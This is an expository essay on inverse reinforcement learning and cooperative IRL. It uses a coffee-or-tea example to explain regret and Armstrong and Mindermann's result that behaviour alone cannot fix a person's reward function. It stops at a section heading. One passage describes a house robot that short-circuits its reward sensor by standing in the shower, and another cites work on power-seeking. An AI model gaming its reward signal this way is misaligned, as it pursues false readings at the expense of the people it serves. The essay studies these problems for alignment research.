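# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the regret of acting on an inferred human policy

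## What must a robot know about a person in order to act for them?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. The learner observes the agent's behaviour and infers a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation and action. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng gave early algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Economists had been studying a closely related problem, dynamic discrete choice, since the 1980s. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that they have arrived at much the same equations.

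The method appeals to roboticists because people find it very hard to write down a reward function, even for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, but rather easy to demonstrate the task. It also works at scale. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and route quality improved by 16 to 24%.

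A robot can predict a person's actions perfectly and still infer a reward function that would lead it to serve them almost as badly as possible. One response is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which treats the human and the robot as partners in a game whose reward only the human knows.

### A drink every morning

A person takes coffee, not tea, every morning. A robot has watched them do it, and from tomorrow the robot must choose the drink.

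A *state* $s$ is the situation in which a choice is made. In the example, it is morning and both jars are on the shelf. An *action* $a$ is something the chooser can do in that state, here make coffee or make tea. A transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. It hardly matters in this example, because both jars are full again the next morning whatever anyone drank. The *reward function* $R(s,a)$ represents how much the person wants action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose coffee is worth 1 to them and tea 0.

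A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, so "coffee every morning" is a policy and so is "toss a coin". The *value* of a policy is the total reward it can expect to earn, with later rewards counting for less by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$V^{\pi}_R(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ \pi\right]$$

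With $\gamma = 0.9$, coffee every morning is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. Tea every morning is worth 0, and choosing by coin flip is worth 5 on average. States, actions, transitions, reward and discount together make up a Markov decision process, the standard setting for this work.

*Regret* is the value that the best available policy would have earned under the true reward function, minus the value actually earned:

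$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) = V^{*}_R - V^{\pi}_R$$

Here $V^{*}_R$ is the value of the best policy for $R$. A robot that serves this person tea every morning has a regret of 10, and one that tosses the coin has a regret of 5. The robot cannot compute either number because it does not know $R$, so only an outside observer who knows $R$ can measure its regret.

The reward function $R$ belongs to the person throughout. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that watches people in the morning. It can learn that they want coffee, but it should not come to want coffee itself. Its fixed objective should be to earn reward for the human, and what it learns about $R$ only makes it better at that.

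In place of $R$, the robot has a *belief*, a probability distribution $b(R)$ over possible reward functions. Suppose it considers only two: the person wants coffee (reward 1 for coffee, 0 for tea), or the person wants tea (reward 0 for coffee, 1 for tea). Before it has seen anything, it gives each a probability of one half.

### Noisy rationality

To update that belief, the robot needs to know how likely a cup of coffee is under each reward function. The usual answer is *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are exponentially more likely:

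$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^{*}_R(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^{*}_R(s,a'))}$$

The quantity $Q^{*}_R(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and acting optimally ever after. Today's drink changes nothing about tomorrow, so for the coffee drinker the two $Q$-values differ by exactly 1. The number $\beta \geq 0$ is the rationality parameter. (Notation varies: some authors write $\alpha$ or $\lambda$ for it, and economists often use $\beta$ for the discount factor.)

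At $\beta = 0$ the person is equally likely to take any action, whatever they want, so the robot's belief stays at one half even after it sees them choose coffee five hundred times. As $\beta$ goes to infinity the person always takes a best action, and a single choice makes the robot certain of what they want. But if the person then takes coffee on Monday and tea on Tuesday, those two choices together have probability zero under both of the robot's hypotheses, and Bayes' rule no longer gives it a belief.

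Between these extremes, each choice adds some evidence. At $\beta = 1$ a person who wants coffee takes it with probability $e/(1+e)$, about 0.73, and a person who wants tea takes coffee with probability 0.27. By Bayes' rule each coffee multiplies the odds on "wants coffee" by $e$, so from even odds the robot's belief rises to 0.73 after one coffee and 0.993 after five. Ramachandran and Amir set IRL up in this way in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). They also worked out that a robot with no more to learn should average the reward functions, weighting each by its probability, and follow the best policy for the average. That policy minimises expected regret because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards. After five coffees, the average reward is 0.993 for coffee and 0.007 for tea, so the robot makes coffee.

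A little noise in a person's choices even helps the robot infer how strong their preferences are. Someone who takes coffee every time, with $\beta$ infinite, reveals that they prefer it but not by how much. Someone who takes it on 73% of mornings reveals a gap of 1 in units of $1/\beta$, and someone who takes it on 99.3% reveals a gap of about 5. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that noisy comparisons between courses of action carry more information about the reward function than noiseless ones. They add that the result depends very heavily on the noise having precisely this form.

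That is a lot of weight for a formula to bear, and some of its assumptions are easy to miss.

The parameter $\beta$ has no natural scale. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that only the product of $\beta$ and differences in reward affects choice. A value of $\beta$ therefore means nothing until someone fixes the unit of reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes language models on people's comparisons of their outputs, normally uses a single fixed $\beta$ for all the feedback, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026).

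The formula also requires that the odds between two actions never depend on which other actions are available. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the exponential form from this requirement and a few others, and notes that it fails when some actions are near-copies of each other. For example, a person who likes coffee and tea equally might pick each half the time. If someone puts out a second, identical jar of coffee, the formula predicts that the person will pick coffee two-thirds of the time.

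The cause of the noise in a person's choices also matters. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, derives the same choice probabilities in two ways. In the economists' derivation, the person always picks what is best for them that day, and their choices look random because the observer cannot see passing shocks to their preferences. In the derivation common in machine learning, the person's preferences are fixed and their choices are spread around the best one. No amount of data on states and actions can distinguish the two explanations, but they affect what a robot should do. Suppose a person usually chooses coffee and occasionally tea. The robot should make coffee every day if the tea is a slip, but it should ask which drink they want if they really prefer tea on those days.

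### What they do, how they choose, what they want

So far the robot has taken noisy rationality for granted. Without it, three things come apart that are easy to run together:

- the *human policy*, which is what the person in fact does in each state;
- the *human model*, which is the learner's assumption about how a reward function turns into behaviour;
- the *reward function*, which is what the person wants.

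A robot can learn the human policy by watching, without any theory of why the person acts that way. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides the field into methods that copy behaviour directly and methods that try to infer the hidden objective. Copying is often good enough, but not when the person's usual choice, such as coffee, runs out, or when the robot could do better than the person it copies, because a record of past choices does not rank options that the person never had or never took.

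The robot needs a model of the human to infer the reward function from the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent the person's actual way of choosing, including biases and errors, as a *planner* $p$, a function that maps a reward function to a policy. The robot observes the policy $\pi$ and must infer $R$ from $p(R) = \pi$, a single equation in which both $p$ and $R$ are unknown.

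Suppose the robot has seen a person make coffee on each of five mornings and tries three models of that person. In the first, the person is noisily rational with $\beta = 1$. In the second, the person makes coffee out of habit, regardless of what they want. In the third, the person's craving for coffee grows the more they want to be a tea drinker.

| Human model | Chance of coffee if they want coffee | Chance of coffee if they want tea | Belief in "wants coffee" after five coffees |
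|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy rationality | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.993 |
| Habit | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Craving | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.007 |

The observations are the same in each row, but the robot ends up sure of coffee, undecided, or sure of tea depending only on the human model.

In this case, the data don't identify the right human model. Noisy rationality and craving gave the five coffees exactly the same probability, about one in ten, so the robot's observations can't distinguish between them. The habit model gave the coffees a probability of 1. A robot that chose its human model by predictive success alone would therefore choose habit and predict each morning's drink correctly, but it would learn nothing about what the person would like to drink.

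Most IRL algorithms model people as perfectly optimal, noisily rational, or maximising causal entropy, a close variant of noisy rationality. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) say that all three models amount to assuming people are noisily optimal, and expect them to be wrong in most situations.

### Two older ambiguities

IRL researchers knew from the beginning that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward function. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace this observation to Russell's 1998 paper. This problem resembles the one with the three human models but is milder.

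Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sort the older ambiguities into representational and experimental ones. The representational kind is about units. Multiply every reward by a positive number, or add the same constant to all of them, and the best policies stay exactly as they were, in every environment. Rewards of 1 and 0 for coffee and tea describe the same person as rewards of 100 and 50. It makes no difference whether the robot counts in dollars or in cents, and it will serve the right drink either way. (A reward function that is constant everywhere also fits any behaviour, since someone who does not care may do anything. Amin and Singh excuse the learner from having to detect that case.)

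The experimental kind of unidentifiability arises when the choices available to a person don't reveal some of their preferences. If a shelf holds only coffee and tea, two people who prefer coffee to tea will both take coffee, even if one loves cocoa and the other hates it. Their choices will differ once cocoa is added. Amin and Singh prove that a learner can recover the reward function, up to units, from a logarithmic number of experiments if it can watch an optimal agent under any transition rules it chooses, over a fixed set of states and actions.

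For a learner confined to one environment, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that some environments leave the reward function ambiguous even after unlimited, idealised feedback. How much this ambiguity matters depends on where the robot will work. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data suffice if the robot stays in the environment where it learned and the task is to compute an optimal policy there. Moving the robot to a new environment is riskier. Imagine a coffee machine that burns one cup in ten. From the person's use of the button, the robot can infer only what a press is worth on average, say 0.9. That average fits a person who values a good cup at 1 and a burnt one at 0, but it also fits one who values a good cup at 0 and a burnt one at 9. On a machine that burns half its cups, a press would be worth 0.5 to the first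 person and 4.5 to the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new environment's transitions differ from the old ones, data of this kind can leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained. The proof relies on rewards that depend on the outcome of an action as well as on the action itself.

The robot can solve this problem by watching the person use the other machine. This works because Amin and Singh assume an optimal agent, so the robot already knows how the person chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that if the robot knows neither what the person wants nor how they choose, observing them in more environments may not help, and the regret can be almost arbitrarily large.

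### Regret against what?

The literature uses "regret" for the gap to any of several benchmarks, and a robot's regret can be low against one and high against another.

Armstrong and Mindermann use the *worst case over reward functions*. They fix the robot's policy $\pi$ and take the largest value of $\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)$ over every reward function $R$ the robot cannot rule out, regardless of how probable $R$ is.

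Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the *gap to a robot that knows the reward function*. They draw a true reward function at random, let the robot infer one from a demonstration, and subtract the value of the policy that is best for the inferred function from the value of the policy that is best for the true one. The subtraction is the same as before, but likely reward functions now count for more than unlikely ones, which changes the figures a great deal. The robot that believes "wants coffee" with probability 0.993 and serves coffee from then on has a worst-case regret of 10, since the person may want tea. Its expected regret is about 0.07 if the belief is sound.

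Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, use the *gap to the best joint policy over many rounds*. In each of $T$ rounds the person has a wish $\theta^{(t)}$, which may change from round to round, and takes an action that the robot sees. The robot then responds. Their "assistance regret" compares what the two earned together with what the best fixed pair of policies, one for the human and one for the robot, would have earned in hindsight:

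$$\max_{\pi_H,\,\pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta^{(t)}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{(t)},\pi_A^{(t)};\theta^{(t)})$$

Under this benchmark, regret includes losses from the person's unhelpful signals as well as from the robot's mistakes, but not losses that no pair could have avoided. Suppose that over 90 mornings the person wants coffee, tea and cocoa 30 times each, that the right drink is worth 1 and any other 0, and that the person can signal only by putting out a red or a blue mug. Two signals can indicate at most two drinks, so the best possible pair gets 60 mornings right. A human and robot who manage 60 have an assistance regret of zero, even though they get 30 fewer drinks right than a robot that knew what the person wanted.

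## Why can a robot that predicts a person perfectly still fail them badly?

Armstrong and Mindermann's (2018) *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, a version of their Occam's razor paper under another title, assumes from the outset that the robot knows what the person does in every state. Such a robot can predict, for example, which drink the person will choose each morning. A robot with little data might fail because it has seen too little, but this one has nothing left to learn from watching. If it still serves the wrong drink, more mornings of observation would not have helped.

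### Any behaviour fits any wish

The robot must still split the policy it knows into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner covers the person's false beliefs, biases and errors. A *decomposition* of a policy $\pi$ is a pair $(p,R)$ with $p(R)=\pi$. The pair is *compatible* with the person if $\pi$ is the policy they follow. Each candidate reward function gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1.

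(The proofs use policies that pick one definite action in each state. If the planner is noisy, compatibility becomes a matter of degree: how probable does the pair make the actions that the robot saw?)

**Theorem 1.** For every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R)=\pi$.

*Proof.* Let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Then $p(R)=\pi$.

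Armstrong and Mindermann rightly call the proof trivial, but it means that watching a person, for however long, doesn't rule out any reward function by itself. It only rules out pairs of a reward function and a way of choosing actions. If someone drinks coffee every morning, they can't both want tea and always take what they want, but they might still want tea.

A planner that ignores its input is the habit model from the drinks example, which may seem like a bit of a trick to a sceptic. Negating a planner creates a more serious problem. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that $-p(R)=p(-R)$. If $(p,R)$ is compatible, then so is $(-p,-R)$, because the two minus signs cancel. The person whose craving for coffee grows with their wish to be a tea drinker is the noisily rational person with both planner and reward negated. The two behave identically in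 every environment, so the robot cannot tell them apart by moving the person to a new kitchen.

Something close to a negated planner can turn up in an ordinary situation. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds two kings, which give her a full house, and only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat her. Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and, judging by the cards, think she is ahead. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win big, and, judging by his confidence, think she is behind. Calling makes sense in both cases, even though the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other in this hand. Both versions of Alice are rational because each acts sensibly on her beliefs, which are part of the planner.

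If Alice were a computer program, an observer could inspect it to see whether she computes her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, provided the observer knew what the program's variables stood for. For a human Alice, it would be easier to watch a hand in which she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would work in practice, but they point out that anyone who interprets Alice's behaviour this way is already assuming a great deal about how people work.

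### Half of everything there is to lose

So the robot cannot rule out any reward function. How much could that cost the person? Let the robot choose any policy $\pi$ it likes, in the same environment or in one with different transitions, and compare its regret under a reward function $R$ with its regret under $-R$. A policy's value under $-R$ is minus its value under $R$, so

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)+\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,-R)=\left(V^{*}_{R}-V^{\pi}_{R}\right)+\left(V^{*}_{-R}+V^{\pi}_{R}\right)=V^{*}_{R}+V^{*}_{-R}.$$

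The robot's policy has dropped out. Whatever it saves under one reward function it pays for under the other.

The right-hand side has a simple meaning. The best policy for $-R$ is the worst policy for $R$, so $V^{*}_{-R}$ is minus the lowest value that anyone could earn under $R$. The sum is therefore the gap between the best and the worst possible outcome under $R$, which is also the largest regret that any policy can have under $R$. Let $R'$ be the reward function for which this gap is widest, and call the gap $M$. The robot's regrets under $R'$ and $-R'$ add up to $M$, so at least one of them is $M/2$ or more. By Theorem 1, both reward functions are compatible with everything the robot has seen. Hence, for every policy,

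$$\max_{R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)\ \geq\ \tfrac{1}{2}M.$$

For the drinks, let $R'$ give coffee +1 and tea −1, so $-R'$ gives coffee −1 and tea +1, and count a single morning. (With a discount factor of 0.9, a lifetime of mornings multiplies every figure by ten.) The gap $M$ is 2. Suppose the person takes coffee on 88% of mornings. Noisy rationality at $\beta=1$ predicts this rate for someone who wants coffee, and the craving model predicts the same rate for someone who wants tea.

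| What the robot serves | Expected regret if they want coffee | Expected regret if they want tea |
|---|---|---|
| Always coffee | 0 | 2 |
| Coffee on 88% of mornings, like the person | 0.24 | 1.76 |
| Whatever a coin toss decides | 1 | 1 |
| Always tea | 2 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 2. The coin toss has the best worst case of any policy, but it still incurs half the maximum possible loss.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proved the bound before it was applied to people, for a robot that reads its reward from a sensor that may be faulty. For example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits the sensor and produces the highest possible reading. That reading may be false, but if the robot leaves to bake cakes instead, the cake reading could be the false one. If any fault is possible, every world has a mirror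 world in which each true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and a corresponding fault produces the same readings. The robot has the same experiences in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both, and its true rewards in the two add up to a constant. The bound holds even if the robot randomises its actions, explores, and adapts to everything it has experienced.

One conference reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper thought the two theorems were essentially the same, with the planner in place of the faulty sensor. The reviewer still thought so after reading their response, and recommended that they put less weight on the theorem and more on their argument about simplicity. That seems fair. On this point, they added the insight that a person's way of choosing can corrupt the signal as thoroughly as a broken sensor can.

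Two ordinary reward functions are enough to prove the bound. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar example with two states, A and B. One reward function gives reward only for being in A, and the other only for being in B. Without discounting, alternating between the states loses half of the attainable value under each reward function, and no policy has a better worst case.

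### What happens to a robot that commits

In their introduction, Armstrong and Mindermann write that if an IRL agent acts on "what it believes is the human policy", its potential regret is maximal. After the proof they call it near-maximal, but the theorem proves only half the maximum. The introduction's wording is also confusing because the robot's belief about the human policy is, by assumption, correct. The potential regret arises when the robot then picks one reward function that fits the policy and optimises it.

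Every policy, however cautious, has a worst-case regret of at least $M/2$, but a robot that commits to one reward function can lose more. If it optimises $R$ when the true reward is $-R$, it gets the lowest possible value, so its regret is the whole gap between best and worst. For $R'$, that gap is $M$. A robot that settles on the craving model and serves tea to a coffee lover has a regret of 2 each morning, twice that of the coin toss, even though it predicts the person's own choices exactly as well as a robot with the right model.

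The regret gets closer to maximal as the number of options grows. Suppose there are $n$ drinks on the shelf, and the person values one at +1 and all the others at −1. A robot that serves each drink equally often picks the right one with probability $1/n$, so its expected regret is $2(1-1/n)$. No other policy has a better worst case, because every policy gives some drink a probability of at most $1/n$, and that drink may be the one the person wants. The regret is 1.33 with three drinks and 1.9 with twenty, while $M$ is still 2, so hedging helps the robot very little when there are many options.

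Committing to one reward function is nevertheless common. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) sort IRL methods by how they handle the many reward functions that fit the same behaviour, in the easier case where the learner knows the human model. "Best-case" methods pick one compatible reward function arbitrarily and deploy its optimal policy, and they cite several empirical studies in which such policies fail to carry over to new settings. "Worst-case" methods minimise the largest regret over the compatible set, which can be overly conservative and is generally hard to compute, so Lazzati and Metelli prefer to average over the set.

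Averaging over the compatible reward functions helps when the human model has already narrowed the set. Without any human model, the opposite of every compatible reward function is also compatible. If the robot weights them all equally, the average reward is zero for every drink, so all policies look equally good.

### Copying the person or optimising for them

A robot that knows the human policy perfectly could simply follow it. The half-maximal bound applies to this robot too. In the second row of the table, the person wants tea but keeps taking coffee, and the copying robot's regret is 1.76. But the person was already losing 1.76 on their own. In the environment where the robot learned the policy, copying produces exactly the same regret as the person's own choices, whatever they want. Optimising an inferred reward function doesn't guarantee this, and can give the worst drink every day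 to someone who was choosing almost perfectly.

One reason to infer a reward function is that a copy of the person's policy cannot outperform the person or adapt to a new setting. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people may want a model of the person that they can interpret, and that a reward function is usually much shorter to state than a policy. Rawat and Rust note that Ng and Russell made the last point in 2000. For example, the goal of reaching the station quickly is shorter to state than a list of which way someone turns at every junction, and it remains useful when a road closes.

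A copied policy handles change badly because the person chose those actions for the circumstances they were in, and might not press the same button on a machine that burns half its cups. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how well the alternative can work. Their learner chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task, looking for those that would reveal most about the reward function. It learned an equally transferable reward function from up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods. But their main guarantees assume that the expert is optimal up to a known amount of noise, so the learner starts with the very thing that Theorem 1 withholds. (If the assumption is off, their error bound grows in proportion to the expert's suboptimality.)

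Even predicting the person may be harder in a new environment than the theorem assumes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an observer who knows an agent's goal and knows that it chooses optimally. In its example, an AI system that picks one of two treatments for patients has correctly learned what each treatment does. It then has to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two internal models fit all the data equally well. Under one, treatment 1 has a good outcome for 80% of these patients and treatment 0 for only 20%. Under the other, the figures are 40% and 80%. The observer therefore cannot tell which treatment the system will choose. Armstrong and Mindermann grant the robot a complete and permanent record of human behaviour, and the bound holds even under this generous assumption.

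Whether a robot can do better than copying a person depends on the planner it assumes for them. If it assumes the person is perfectly rational, any reward function it infers will make the person's own policy optimal, so in the same environment it cannot improve on copying them, judged by that reward. If it assumes noisy rationality, it treats the 12% of mornings with tea as slips and serves coffee every day, which improves on copying by 0.24 per morning if the assumption is right. If it assumes craving, it treats the 88% of mornings with coffee as the mistakes. In a familiar environment, the robot can improve on copying only by deciding which of the person's actions were errors. The human policy does not contain that information, so predicting it better only makes the robot a more accurate copy.

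### Is the worst case a fair test?

An obvious objection to the theorem is that it takes the worst case over every reward function and allows any planner, including ones no human has ever had. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the result is unsurprising given that they place no restrictions on the planner. Everitt and colleagues likewise concede that if every sensor fault is possible, nothing connects the robot's readings to the truth. Another reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper objected that nobody in it observes a human doing a task, and that existing methods perform well enough despite the known ambiguity. The essay *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* also grants that the result can seem "highly theoretical", because most people find it obvious what other people want.

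Worst-case regret also ignores how likely the worst case is. A robot that is rightly 99% sure the person wants coffee need not give much weight to its worst-case regret, and neither does the robot that had seen five coffees.

The reply is to ask where the 99% came from. Both $(p,R)$ and $(-p,-R)$ predict the same behaviour, so by Bayes' rule the behaviour leaves the odds between them exactly where they were:

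$$\frac{P(p,R\mid \pi)}{P(-p,-R\mid \pi)}=\frac{P(p,R)}{P(-p,-R)}$$

Even if the robot watches the person every morning for a lifetime, it will keep the odds it started with, whether those were 99 to 1 in favour of the ordinary reading over the negated one or even. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to David Hume's argument that no one can derive an *ought* from an *is*. Here the *is* is the person's behaviour and the *ought* is their reward function, which the robot should be pursuing. Inferring the reward function from the behaviour requires an assumption about how people's wants influence their actions, and no amount of behaviour can supply that assumption.

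This reply is correct. Real designers do make assumptions, and even a very weak one, that people take what they want more often than what they don't, breaks the tie between $R$ and $-R$. The theorem is therefore poor evidence that real robots will serve tea to coffee lovers. It is better evidence that part of a robot's knowledge of human wishes always comes from its designer, and that we can't tell from how well the robot predicts people whether the designer got that part right.

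Armstrong and Mindermann re-examine an experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues simulated people walking around a small town with vegetarian cafés, noodle shops and a chain of doughnut stores. Some of these people let a nearby doughnut store divert them from their long-term plans, and some did not know which restaurants were open. The researchers' program inferred both the preferences and the type of planner fairly accurately, but it had only six planners to choose from, and none of them was anti-rational. Even then, the behaviour sometimes narrowed down the combination of preferences and planner without determining either one, which led to conclusions of the form "either this person's choices are very noisy, or they fail to foresee their own temptations".

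Somewhat stronger assumptions let an observer infer somewhat more. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning to act well, and assumes only that their average regret shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can then infer the person's favourite action in each state but, in general, nothing else about what they want. A robot could learn to serve coffee this way, but not what to serve when the coffee runs out. If the observer instead assumes that the person is noisily rational, it can bound its error about the reward function, depending on how often the person visits each state. The paper adds that real people cannot satisfy this assumption perfectly, since they would have to know the exact value of everything they might do.

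A robot cannot learn a person's biases and wishes together from the same behaviour "without more assumptions", according to an editor's note to Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*. It can, however, learn about biases from another kind of data. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on behaviour paired with the reward functions behind it, so that the model learns to infer what someone wanted directly from what they did. This method needs no theory of how people choose, and with enough data it makes the best inference that the behaviour allows. On simulated robotics tasks, it coped even with arbitrarily bad demonstrations. This does not contradict the theorem, because the paired reward functions supply the missing *ought*. Someone has to know what the demonstrators wanted in the training cases, and new people have to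 express their wishes in the same way as the demonstrators.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose giving the robot a few *normative assumptions*, which favour one planner-reward pair over another even though both predict the same behaviour. In their example, a spelling bee contestant asked to spell "normative" gets as far as "N, O, A", swears, calls himself an idiot and looks at the floor. Taken purely as behaviour, these reactions are more actions for the planner to explain. A person watching takes them as a sign that he wanted to spell the word correctly and failed. If the robot may assume that embarrassment means this, it has some evidence about what he wanted that does not depend on his having acted well. The assumption needs care, since a robot that set out to minimise embarrassment could keep people away from spelling bees.

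People fairly often agree about what a person's behaviour shows they want, which is probably why the problem of inferring it looks so artificial to them. They already share most of the assumptions needed and rarely notice using them. A robot would have to get those assumptions from somewhere, and the easiest source would be a general rule that favours simple explanations over contrived ones.

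## Does preferring the simplest explanation solve the problem?

Most arguments for radical scepticism make no difference in practice. The essay *bias in rationality is much worse than noise* counts Descartes's demon and the no-free-lunch theorems among them. No-free-lunch theorems usually stop mattering once someone favours simple hypotheses over contrived ones. For example, a robot that has seen coffee on five hundred mornings can't rule out "coffee for five hundred mornings, then tea for ever". But that rule is longer than "coffee every morning", so if the robot favours short rules it will predict coffee, and it will usually be right.

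Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this remedy fails when the robot has to split a person's behaviour into a planner and a reward function.

### Counting the bits

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that prints a full description of it. The word "coffee" repeated a million times has low complexity, because a one-line loop prints it. A list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list will print it.

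The usual way to turn this into a prior is to give a hypothesis of complexity $K$ bits a weight of $2^{-K}$, so that each extra bit halves its probability. Since behaviour cannot separate the compatible pairs, only this prior is left:

$$P(p,R \mid \pi) \;\propto\; 2^{-K(p,R)} \quad \text{for every pair with } p(R)=\pi.$$

Complexity depends on the programming language. A language could give the true pair the code "0" and every other pair a very long code. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, but depending on the languages, that number can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore prove their results for "reasonable" languages, meaning those that can express a few basic operations briefly. This restriction seems fair, because a designer would already have to know the true pair to write a language that gives it the code "0".

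### Three explanations nobody would accept

Suppose a person makes coffee whenever there is coffee, and tea when it has run out. Armstrong and Mindermann show how to build three *degenerate* pairs from any such policy $\pi$.

The *indifferent planner* $p_\pi$ from the proof of Theorem 1 returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it is given, so $p_\pi(0)=\pi$ when the reward is zero everywhere. The program for this planner and reward pair consists of the program for $\pi$, an instruction to ignore the input, and a function that always outputs zero.

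The *greedy planner* $p_g$ takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. Pair it with the reward function $R_\pi$, which gives 1 to the action the person would take and 0 to every other action. In each state the planner finds the single 1 and does what the person does:

$$p_g(R_\pi)(s)=\arg\max_a R_\pi(s,a)=\pi(s).$$

Beyond the program for $\pi$, this pair needs a loop that compares rewards and a line that checks whether an action matches the person's.

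Negating both the planner and the reward gives another pair that reproduces $\pi$. The planner $-p_g$ takes the action with the lowest reward, and $-R_\pi$ gives $-1$ to the person's action and 0 to the rest, so the planner takes the person's action. This pair's description is two minus signs longer.

| Pair | What it implies about the person | What a robot optimising the reward serves when there is coffee |
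|---|---|---|
| $(p_\pi,\,0)$ | They want nothing | Any drink |
| $(p_g,\,R_\pi)$ | They want to do exactly what they do | Coffee |
| $(-p_g,\,-R_\pi)$ | They want to do anything else | Any drink but coffee |

The greedy pair looks harmless here, but a robot that used it would repeat all the person's mistakes.

To see why these pairs are simple, start from the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is, and call its complexity $K_{\min}$. A program that contains this pair can apply the planner to the reward function, which gives $\pi$, and then build any of the degenerate pairs from $\pi$. If the language can express all of that in at most $c$ extra bits, then

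$$K_{\min}\;\le\;K(p_\pi,0)\;\le\;K_{\min}+c,$$

and the same holds for the other two pairs. This is their Proposition 7. It means that no explanation of the person, including the true one, can be more than $c$ bits simpler than "they want nothing".

How much this proves depends on $c$. An advantage of 20 bits would make the true explanation about a million times more probable than a degenerate one, which would satisfy most designers. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that each step is short (in most languages the greedy planner is a simple loop), but they don't give a value for $c$. A NeurIPS reviewer asked for an upper limit on a similar constant in an earlier draft, but the published paper doesn't include one.

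Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, but the indifferent pair would stay close to the minimum even if the measure counted it, because that pair runs the person's policy only once. The greedy pair seems slower, since it runs the policy once for every action it compares, but it also stays close to the minimum if the planner can read the reward function's source code, detect that it is a wrapper around $\pi$, and run $\pi$ directly. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, fails because each degenerate pair has a trivial planner or a trivial reward function. Requiring the two to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but using the indifferent pair in half the states and the greedy pair in the other half would get around this requirement.

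### A reward function and its opposite

Negation works for every pair, as it did for the craving model, because the two minus signs cancel and $(-p,-R)$ produces the same policy as $(p,R)$. A program for $p$ becomes a program for $-p$ if it first flips the sign of its input. The complexities of $(p,R)$ and $(-p,-R)$ therefore differ by at most $c$ (Proposition 8). Even a designer who excluded the degenerate pairs would still have both the true explanation and its negative, at nearly the same length.

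The gap in length should be very small in this case. Many programming languages have both a "max" and a "min", which are equally long. Which version is shorter depends on the language's conventions, not on the person. Suppose "wants coffee and pursues it" is three bits shorter than "wants tea and avoids it". The robot then has odds of 8 to 1 on coffee, whatever it sees. A robot whose language had the opposite conventions could have odds of 8 to 1 on tea.

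### Is the true explanation really longer?

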